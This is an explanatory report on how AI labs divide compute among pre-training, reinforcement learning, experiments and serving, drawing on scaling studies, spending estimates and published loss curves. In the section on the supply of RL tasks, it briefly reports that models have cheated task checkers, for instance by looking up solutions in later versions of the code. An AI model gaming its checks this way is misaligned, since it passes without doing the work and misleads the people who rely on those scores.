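The best setting also depended on how the runs were scored. Runs with the most updates usually did best on final answers, but a middle setting scored best when a model judged the quality of the reasoning. When Wilhelm and Kao predicted the reward of held-out runs, a formula that ignored the split was more accurate than any that used it. The study is therefore more useful as a way to account for compute than as evidence for a particular split.

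### More problems or more rollouts per problem

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divided the rollouts themselves. The total number of rollouts in a run is

C = problems per update × rollouts per problem × number of updates

The budget here includes only rollouts because the compute for updates grows in proportion to them. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 1,638,400 rollouts and uses 32 problems per update. With 8 rollouts per problem it can make 6,400 updates, and with 512 it can make only 100.

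The team spent about 120,000 GPU-hours testing such choices, mainly on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They used an easy set of 6,000 math problems, which the starting model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, and a hard set of 5,000, which it solved in at most 1 of 16 attempts. Rollouts per problem ranged from 8 to 2,048.

Runs with few rollouts per problem improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with more rollouts improved more slowly but reached higher scores. The best number of rollouts therefore rose with the budget, up to 512 on the easy set and a lower number on the hard set. On the easy set, even 2,048 rollouts gave no further gain. Tan, Geng and colleagues found the same tendency in a smaller test with 4 to 32 rollouts, part of a study of model size discussed next.

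GRPO, the usual algorithm in these experiments, scores each rollout relative to the others for the same problem. If all of them succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. When a model solves a problem in 3% of attempts, 8 rollouts all fail 78% of the time, while 64 all fail only 14% of the time. Extra rollouts help the model find rare solutions, but they waste compute on problems it cannot solve at all, which is why the best number of rollouts per problem was lower on the hard set.

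A lab can avoid some of the waste by varying the number of rollouts per problem. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) describes a method that starts with a few rollouts per problem, estimates whether the full group will contain both successes and failures, and drops the problem if that looks unlikely. The saved rollouts go to new problems.

More rollouts also help when a lab trains on many problems, because an update that helps on one can make the model worse at another. With a single problem, a lab should in theory prefer more updates to more rollouts, since some of the remaining error shrinks only with the number of updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues compared 8 rollouts per problem over 16 passes through the easy set with 128 rollouts per problem over a single pass, which uses the same compute. With 128, the model improved more evenly and ended with fewer problems it could no longer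 solve.

The resulting rule depends on what limits the lab:

- If its chips fix the number of rollouts per update, the lab should use many problems with few rollouts each when it can afford few updates. As the number of updates grows, it should move to fewer problems with more rollouts each.
- If it can choose all three quantities, it should set the rollouts per problem according to its total budget, use the smallest number of problems per update that keeps training stable, and spend the rest on updates.

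On the easy set, changing the number of rollouts per problem changed the score by 9.2%, while changing the number of problems per update changed it by only 1.9%. This pattern is less dependable for hard problems, where the two effects were similar in size and the best choice kept switching as the number of updates grew. It also depends on having enough problems. With 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best number of rollouts stopped rising at 256 because the model began to overfit.

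### A larger model or more updates

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran RL on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They fitted the failure rate, which is the share of test problems a model gets wrong, with

log(failure rate) = −k × log(RL compute) + constant

and found that k rises with the number of parameters N as K/(1 + N₀/N). For models without instruction training, one fit gave K = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. The table shows what those values imply, together with the accuracy the models reached after RL.

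| Model size (parameters) | Fall in failure rate from ten times the RL compute | Problems solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3% | 12% |
| 7 billion | 10% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 20% | 54% |
| 72 billion | 23% | 61% |

Larger models generally did better with the same RL compute, but the advantage shrank above 32 billion parameters. The largest model uses 2.25 times as much compute per token as the 32-billion-parameter model, so it gets fewer than half as many updates from the same budget. The 32-billion-parameter model was therefore ahead at small budgets, and the largest model overtook it as compute increased. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise found that the best model size grows predictably with training compute in RL outside language models.

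Tan and colleagues obtained equally close fits with Llama 3, another family of open models. But the gains were narrow. RL on mathematics barely changed scores in programming and science, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

The comparison leaves out pre-training compute. Pre-training a model with 72 billion parameters takes about ten times as much compute as pre-training one with 7 billion on the same text. The study is therefore useful for choosing among base models a lab already has, but not for deciding which size to pre-train.

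### Pope's argument for smaller models

Reiner Pope addressed that second decision in a lecture for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The estimate that models may be 100 times past the 2022 optimum comes from his calculation, which is based on the compute that a smaller model saves in generating rollouts and serving customers.

Pope assumes that a lab spends a third of its compute on each of pre-training, RL and serving. He bases this on a rule of thumb that, when one quantity falls as another rises, their total is often lowest where the two are equal. The rule is only approximate, and in Epoch AI's example of training and inference, the best split was two to one.

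Pre-training takes 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token. Serving takes 2, but Pope assumes that chips are only about 30% as efficient at generating text as at pre-training, so the effective figure is nearly 7. RL takes between 2 and 6, depending on how many rollouts the lab trains on, with a similar loss of efficiency. The number of parameters cancels out, so a lab that splits its compute equally among the three uses will process roughly the same number of tokens in each.

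Pope then guesses the traffic:

1. A large lab serves about 500 million tokens per second, of which perhaps 50 million come from any one model.
2. If the model stays in service for two months, it generates about 260 trillion tokens, which he rounds to 200 trillion.
3. Equal spending implies that the lab also pre-trained the model on about 200 trillion tokens.
4. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, the 2022 rule recommends only 2 trillion tokens, so the lab has used 100 times as many.

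The departure is smaller than it sounds. This pre-training run would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. With the same compute, the 2022 rule gives a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. Pope's model has a tenth as many parameters and is trained on ten times as many tokens.

Pope guessed the model's size, but the 2022 loss formula gives a way to check his conclusion. Making a model 1% larger adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, RL and serving, while adding 1% more text raises only the cost of pre-training. If pre-training takes a share s of the total, the best balance between the two penalties in the formula becomes

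n × q/D^n = s × m × p/N^m

When s is a third and the exponents are similar, the lab should add text until the penalty for too little text is a third as large as the penalty for too small a model. In the 2022 estimate, each doubling of the text cuts the penalty for too little text by about 18%. The best number of tokens per parameter is then about 50 times the usual number, reasonably close to Pope's 100.

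The chess experiment, however, found no systematic departure from the 2022 rule, even with 20% to 28% of compute going to RL. One reason is that Shen and colleagues counted only training compute, not serving compute. The other is that larger models gained slightly more from the same RL FLOPs than smaller models pre-trained on the same number of tokens, even though the larger models generated fewer rollouts. The results of Tan and colleagues suggest the same. Pope's argument instead assumes a fixed number of RL tokens, so RL takes more compute with a larger model. If larger models need fewer rollouts, RL gives a lab little reason to choose a smaller one.

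Serving still raises the best ratio of training tokens to parameters. If RL drops out of the calculation and pre-training and serving use the same compute, s is a half and the best ratio is about 12 times the usual one. The experiments in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* support this part of Pope's argument, at very small scale. With equal compute for pre-training and for answering, a model with 37 million parameters solved 58% of simple reasoning problems, while the best model that followed the 2022 rule, with 901 million parameters, solved 18%. The small model had about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and could make 27 attempts at each question, while the large one could make one. A question counted as solved if any attempt was correct, which favours the small model.

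Google trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, or about 890 per parameter. Microsoft AI trained its much larger base model on about 860 tokens for each parameter it uses to process a token. Both ratios are more than 40 times the 2022 ratio and fall between the estimates with and without RL, although neither developer's traffic is public.

### How the division changes the measured return to RL

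The constant b in the basic formula is the gain from more RL compute under a particular recipe. If a lab keeps using 8 rollouts per problem as its budget grows, its scores will level off early and it will underestimate b at large budgets. Khatri and colleagues used 16 rollouts per problem in their standard setup, so the ceiling they measured may partly reflect that choice.

A better division of compute can also make b look smaller. *DUET* (2026) describes a method that decides which problems get rollouts and how long each rollout may be. With half the token budget, it outperformed every method it was compared with at full budget. Its lead over the strongest of them grew as the budget shrank, so its scores rose less with extra compute than that method's did. Someone who measured only that rise would conclude that RL had become less worthwhile, although DUET's method scored higher at every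 budget tested.

To estimate b properly, a lab should find the best recipe at each of several RL budgets and fit the curve through those results. This takes many more runs than scaling up one recipe and leaves less compute for the final model.

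## Experiments, time and chips as limits on the split

Under the basic formula, a lab that does almost no RL should put all its new compute into RL until marginal returns are equal across training methods. In practice a lab can't do this at once, because it first needs experiments to find an RL recipe that works at large scale, and then time, chips and practice tasks to use the extra compute.

### How much compute goes to final runs

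*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much three companies spent on the final runs of models they released.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

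The rest went to experiments, basic research, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu matched this spending to models released about one quarter later, since companies pay for training months before a release. They converted each model's FLOPs into dollars by assuming that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pre-training and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For RL, they assumed 5% to 20% of top speed in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, so the cost of the RL runs is especially uncertain.

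MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12% (range 6% to 24%). This lower share is a lower bound because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

The OpenAI figure rests on press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI counted $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research. The reports gave only $1 billion for research, as one year's part of a cost spread over several years, and Epoch AI doubled it by assuming two years. If the cost was spread over three years, the final runs' share falls to 8%. Most of the final-run money went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, and the middle of those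 ranges gives a cost of about $390 million.

These are shares of spending. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably take a larger share of FLOPs.

If the final run takes 10% of a lab's R&D compute, raising the RL share of that run from 10% to 33% moves only 2.3% of the R&D compute. A lab can find that much compute easily, but finding a recipe that uses it well is much harder.

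### What experiments are worth

Experiments produce a better recipe, which a lab can use in every later run. To add experiments to the basic formula, suppose a lab does one final run a year. It uses E units of compute for that year's experiments and F units for the run, dividing F optimally between pre-training and RL. If the experiments make the whole recipe m times as efficient, the run does the work of mF units with the old recipe.

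One more unit for the final run adds (a + b)/F to capability. The value of one more unit for experiments depends on how fast research speeds up with compute. Sholto Douglas, who was then working on Google's Gemini models, guessed in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that ten times the compute would make the Gemini programme about five times faster. That corresponds to progress growing as E^0.7. One more unit of experiments then adds (a + b) × 0.7 × ln m/E to this year's model, and the same to each later model that uses the better recipe. If n yearly models benefit and the lab values them equally, marginal returns are equal when

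E/F = 0.7 × n × ln m

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, so m is about 3.

| Yearly models that benefit | Best share for the final run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 12% |

The calculation gives the shares that Denain and Wu found if a recipe stays useful for roughly 4 to 12 years. That seems long, and the shares could be low for other reasons. Some of the remaining compute went to synthetic data and unreleased models, and Douglas's figure was an offhand guess. The calculation still explains why a lab would give experiments more than half its compute even if each improvement helped only a few models.

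A lab that can copy others should need fewer experiments, and so put a larger share of its spending into final runs. Denain and Wu tested this on their three companies. MiniMax, which spends far less than OpenAI, does put a larger share into final runs, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide margins of error, Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

### Why labs still do large runs

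Patel asked Douglas why labs don't give experiments an even larger share of compute, if compute is what limits research. Douglas answered that every pre-training team has to choose between its research programme and scaling up the best recipe it has found so far. Large runs provide information that small ones can't, and a team that only ran small experiments could end up with an efficient recipe that doesn't scale.

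A large run therefore produces a model and also tests the recipe, which raises its marginal return above (a + b)/F. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that companies get only one or a few of these tests at their largest scale. By the time they have learned to train well at that scale, they are moving to a bigger cluster, so they probably always lose some efficiency in their biggest runs.

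In May 2025, Patel asked Douglas, by then at Anthropic, why labs were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a base model and perhaps a million on RL. Douglas compared the choice to launching a space mission, where a ship that leaves later with better engines may arrive first. He said a lab should be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits a lot of compute.

He also thought RL was easier to scale up in steps. A lab can add RL to a finished model, release the result and then add more, as OpenAI did when it used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1. A mistake halfway through pre-training can spoil the whole run. So a lab that is unsure of both its pre-training and RL recipes risks less by expanding RL first, even if the expected returns are equal.

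### How long a run should last

The space-mission argument also limits how long a run should last. Suppose a lab needs a model by a fixed date and can't change its chips or recipe once the run starts. If it starts earlier, it has more time to train but uses older technology. When technology improves at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years does useful work in proportion to

L × e^(−gL)

The longest worthwhile training run lasts 1/g years, where g is the continuous yearly rate at which chips and algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* first applied this rule to chips alone, where g = 0.281 gives 3.55 years. Another scenario in the report adds progress in algorithms, and Epoch AI has since updated its figures. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips give 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year, g is about 1.40 and the longest worthwhile run is 8.6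 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, it will reach the limit around May 2027 (range August 2025 to September 2029). Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so at the limit labs would need to add chips faster to maintain that growth.

Labs have good reason to keep training runs much shorter than the limit. By the formula, a 4.3-month run does 82% as much useful work as an 8.6-month run that ends on the same date, and it leaves the chips free for experiments during the first 4.3 months.

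The limit applies more strictly to pre-training than to RL. A lab can change the algorithm, the tasks and the base model partway through an RL run, as Microsoft AI did, and so benefit from new research without starting again. Epoch AI notes that developers can also add new chips during a run, which loosens the limit for both pre-training and RL.

### Steps that must follow one another

Time also limits RL because each update changes the model that generates the next batch of rollouts. In the usual synchronous method, every rollout in a batch must finish before the update. Suppose the longest rollout in each batch has 100,000 tokens and the model generates 50 tokens a second. Each step then takes at least 33 minutes, and 5,000 steps take at least 115 days, however many chips the lab has.

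More chips let the lab generate more rollouts per step, but the gains level off, as they did beyond 512 rollouts per problem in experiments by Cheng, Xie and colleagues. When time is short, the marginal return to RL compute can therefore fall much faster than it does in experiments run without a deadline.

A few long rollouts cause much of the delay. *Heddle* (2026) measured a coding task in which the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median one. In the runs *BatchGen* (2026) analysed, the last eight or fewer rollouts took 30% to 80% of the generation time, and most chips were idle during that time. Dropping these rollouts would save time, but *DORA* (2026) argues that they contain the long chains of reasoning that RL most needs.

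Adding chips for generation helps only partly, because each attempt still has to wait for its own tokens and for the programs it runs. *PEARL* (2026) reports that when a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on software tasks, rollouts took 81.8% of the run time even though they had four times as many chips as training.

A lab can avoid some of the waiting by training asynchronously, generating rollouts while it updates the model, but the rollouts then come from slightly outdated versions of the model. *ReFlow* (2026) describes a "staleness dilemma" in which training with a small delay still has to wait for the slowest rollouts, while a long delay makes training unstable. *WAR* (2026) adds that synchronous training is easier to debug and reproduce. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most large-scale RL on language models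 is still synchronous, although *PEARL* describes growing use of asynchronous training in industry.

Continuing unfinished rollouts while the lab updates the model can double the number of updates in the same time, according to Kourabi and Patel (2026) in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. This gain is still much smaller than the tenfold increases in RL compute that labs have made between models.

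### Chips that several teams need

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOPs in 2025 would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He thought OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of the year and that the run would need at least 200,000. He called such a run "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed the chips for users and experiments.

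His estimate may even be low. An H100, the main Nvidia chip of the time, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. At 40% of that speed, the run would need about 325,000 chips for 90 days. The article cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving users, which would leave only 280,000 chips for everything else. Using all of them, OpenAI would have needed about 104 days for the run, with nothing left for experiments. It released GPT-5 instead, with less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5.

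The chips also had to be close together, because spreading a run over several sites makes it less efficient. Only xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis was thought large enough for a run of this size. RL rollouts are easier to spread out, since a lab can generate them on different chips from those that update the model. A lab with many medium-sized clusters may do more RL than the formula recommends because some of its chips are of little use for a very large pre-training run.

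The best split also depends on the type of chip. Kourabi and Patel note that Amazon's Trainium chips offer cheap memory, which makes them attractive for generating rollouts. A lab with several types of chip should compare the marginal returns of pre-training and RL separately for each type. Two labs with the same a and b can therefore have different best RL shares if their chips differ.

Serving users competes with both stages of training for compute. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that serving takes 30% to 50% of a lab's compute, while Downing reports at most 27% for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Serving competes most directly with RL, because both mainly generate text. If xAI can sell all the text that Grok 4 writes for $15 per million tokens, an RL rollout of 500,000 tokens uses chip time that could have earned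 $7.50. Serving also brings in money immediately, while training pays off only after a release.

The chip limit has since loosened. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and a run on 325,000 chips would use 19% of that capacity.

### The supply of tasks

Pre-training can use text that people have already written, but a lab has to build most RL tasks. An RL environment is the setting a model works in, such as a copy of a company's code or a simulated website. Each task adds an instruction and a checker that scores the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build environments, and many of them named quality control as the main obstacle to producing more.

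Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on a task in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, and one suggested discarding the task once the model succeeds in about 70%. The checker must also be hard to cheat. Models have found ways to pass without doing the work, for example by looking up the solution in later versions of the code. RL on a task with a checker that can be cheated teaches the model to cheat, so more compute can make the result worse.

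Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Labs pay four to five times as much for tasks that no competitor can buy.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, compared these prices with the cost of the compute that a task uses. They assumed 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each at Grok 4's price, which comes to $480 per task in each run, or $2,400 if a lab reuses the task in five runs. They concluded that labs should also spend thousands of dollars making each task, because a poor task wastes the compute.

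Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, and others have lower estimates. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* assumes that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1, which puts compute at $10 to $1,000 per task. It agrees that a lab should spend a similar order of magnitude on a task and on the compute for it. Most of the difference comes from the price of a rollout, because the higher estimate uses the $15 per million tokens that customers pay, which includes the seller's profit.

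The cost of tasks lowers the best RL share of compute. If a lab uses $2,400 of compute per task and each task costs $200 to $2,000, tasks account for 8% to 45% of its RL spending. Suppose the lab pays for chips and tasks from one budget, and the number of tasks it needs grows in proportion to its RL compute. With a = 2 and b = 1, it should still spend a third of the budget on RL, but part of that third now pays for tasks, so the best RL share of compute falls from 33% to between 21% and 32%.

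Good tasks are slow to produce, so money isn't the only limit. Kourabi and Patel describe a project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, or about 5%. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. At $480 of compute per task, one run on that many tasks would use only about $12 million of compute. A $1 billion RL run would need about 2 million tasks.

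A lab can create more tasks by having a model insert bugs into working code, but Erdil and colleagues argue that automatically generated tasks are less varied and give weaker signals. Mathematics problems are cheap to produce, but the founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics transfers less well to other skills. A lab that runs out of good tasks can only repeat old ones, so the marginal return to RL drops towards zero and the rest of its compute should go to pre-training or experiments.

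Some work is hard to turn into training tasks. Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. Coding is grindable because a lab can copy a software project as many times as it needs. A thousand agents can't practise buying things on Amazon's real website, because Amazon would block them. Running a business or winning a court case takes months, and nobody can replay either.

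Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours or days, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times at trivial cost. In fields that depend on physical experiments, the supply of results probably limits RL long before compute does.

People disagree about how much progress would speed up if labs had better RL environments. Some think labs have so far trained on poor environments, so RL will improve sharply once they get good ones. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that labs have been improving their environments all along, and that past progress already reflects those improvements. It expects better environments to account for a substantial part of future progress without pushing it above the existing trend, though it says AI systems that can build their own environments could change this.

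## How labs have divided compute since 2023

Until late 2024, frontier labs spent nearly all their training compute on pre-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts the share at 90% to 99% in the years when officials were drafting the EU AI Act. With the illustrative values a = 2 and b = 1, a lab that spent 99% on pre-training could have matched its results with about 40% of the total compute by choosing the best split.

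That calculation assumes an RL method that can use the extra compute well, which labs did not have until around September 2024, when OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. Before then b was small, and a 99-to-1 split may have been close to optimal.

### The large runs of 2024

In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported that labs had mostly released smaller models with surprisingly strong results over the previous year. Google's mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well as its earlier top model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the larger Claude 3 Opus on a number of benchmarks. Bloomberg and The Information had also reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were disappointed by recent large training runs.

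SemiAnalysis disputed this in Anthropic's case. It said that Claude 3.5 Opus trained well, but that Anthropic kept it in-house and used it to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to score its answers. Serving costs made this attractive. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A lab that can transfer most of a large model's ability to a smaller, cheaper one has little reason to sell the large one.

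If that account is right, the large run was still useful because its pre-training compute improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though that compute would not be counted in Sonnet's own run.

OpenAI meant its large run, Orion, to succeed GPT-4. The Information reported that Orion beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as "a big disaster".

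### Two labs publish their pre-training loss

For years outsiders could judge these runs only by the finished products. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post giving the pre-training loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. He argued in the post that labs should use this measure to agree on common limits on development.

The test text comes from OpenAI's internal code. Staff prefer it because it isn't public, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes an OpenAI researcher joking that a model "is its monorepo loss". The monorepo is the single repository that holds the company's code.

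OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a 2026 model. These correspond to geometric average probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the actual next token.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He compared loss with the finished models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. The table gives the main figures as the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心 reported them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

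| Model | Year of release | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
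| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

A second Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the same scores for the GPT models and rounds the three Sonnet scores to 130, 133 and 140.

The two companies' model losses are on different scales. If they were comparable, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have had a far better base model in 2024 than GPT-6.2 Astra had in late 2026. The index scores are more comparable, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

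### What OpenAI gained from each method

OpenAI's models in the table provide something close to a controlled comparison of pretraining and RL. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, which fits Kourabi and Patel's claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. They credit post-training with all of the gains in OpenAI's flagship models over those 18 months. GPT-4.5, which had a better base model but no comparable RL, scored 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3.

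These scores give a rough estimate of a and b. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. If GPT-4o used about as much as GPT-4, that tenfold increase added 10 points. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and the score rose by 6.5 points. The ratio of a to b is then about 1.5, and the best RL share is about 39%. That is higher than the 25% implied by Ord's table, but within the 33% to 40% implied by a commenter's revision of it.

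The estimate uses only one pair of models for each method. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's compute, and o3 probably had a better RL recipe than o1 as well as more compute. The 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 does not improve the estimate, because it reflects the introduction of a new method as well as more compute for it.

In Ord's rough illustration, o1's RL took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so a tenfold increase added compute equal to only 9% of the pre-training run and gained 6.5 points. A tenfold increase in pre-training added 900% and gained 10 points. RL therefore gained about 65 times as much per unit of compute. Under the basic formula, a lab in this situation should put all new compute into RL, and OpenAI largely did so with o1 and o3.

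OpenAI's compute allocation for GPT-4.5 conflicts with the formula only in hindsight. OpenAI would have committed the chips before it knew how well RL would scale, and it couldn't recover the compute. It could have applied heavy RL to the new base model, which the chess results suggest would have produced larger gains per unit of compute than RL on GPT-4o's base model.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

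Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor.

Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and that new reasoning methods let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 took about $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would match it. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data and notes that it varies between benchmarks.

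If tripling the compute for either method helps equally, a equals b and the best split is half and half, which is a reason to move compute from pre-training to post-training. The tenfold saving is a gain in efficiency, which alone is not a reason to spend less. A lab with $202 million and equal constants should spend $101 million on each method and get a much better model than GPT-4.5. The basic formula therefore predicts OpenAI's shift toward post-training but not the fall in its total compute.

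Epoch AI attributes the fall to limits on how quickly labs can scale post-training. A lab needs enough good practice tasks and has to test each new recipe, which takes more time and compute on a large model, partly because the model must run through all the tasks. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's lead in coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. In Epoch's account, OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as its tasks and experiments allowed, then released the result.

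OpenAI may also have chosen a smaller model because it is cheaper to serve. Epoch AI gives this explanation less weight, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a small model to imitate it.

The final run was smaller, but Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the share spent on final runs probably fell further.

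GPT-5 fits a wider pattern. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. Some of the models trained with the most compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform competitors trained with less.

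RL compute was growing much faster at the same time. Epoch AI cites an estimate of tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL would go from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected the period when gains took little compute to last only slightly more than another year, and guessed that OpenAI's next flagship would again use more training compute.

### OpenAI's pre-training stands still, then improves

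OpenAI's loss figures show how little pre-training contributed during this period. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which came out two years later. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the points off OpenAI's chart, notes on his blog, thezvi, that even GPT-5.2 had a loss close to GPT-4's almost three years later. He concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning.

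The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's chart. They estimated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal OpenAI model, whose loss, according to 机器之心, is 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

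When one base model serves several releases, the formula implies that a lab should extend RL on an old base model for a while and then spend a large amount on a new one. OpenAI's record fits this pattern, though choice may not fully explain it. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had now "fixed their pretraining problems", which implies that it would have liked a better base model sooner. They also credited Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with significant gains from scaling up pre-training in the same period.

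### Anthropic's record

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, have the same loss to three decimal places. Their index scores rose by 10.5 points, 7.6 of which came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. As at OpenAI, the gains came from post-training. Kaplan uses both sets of figures to show that loss does not measure what RL adds.

Anthropic's pre-training then improved. The company's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus a year later, 0.279 for the three Sonnets and 0.250 for Mythos Preview by April 2026. Three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 reached 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, with index scores of 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3.

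The released models only weakly support 机器之心's description of the 2026 part of the curve as much steeper than the rest. Their loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by about 0.025 a year from then to Mythos Preview, and by at most about 0.03 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. The internal models' loss fell faster, by about 0.05 a year between August and November, but that estimate rests on three models in three months. Anthropic's pre-training has therefore sped up much less than OpenAI's, or had fewer problems to begin with.

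The 2026 figures also show gains from both methods within a few months. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the index rose 4.7 points while the loss hardly moved, from 0.250 to 0.248. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the index rose 4.8 points and the loss fell by 0.011. The August internal model had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower on the index, probably because it had less post-training.

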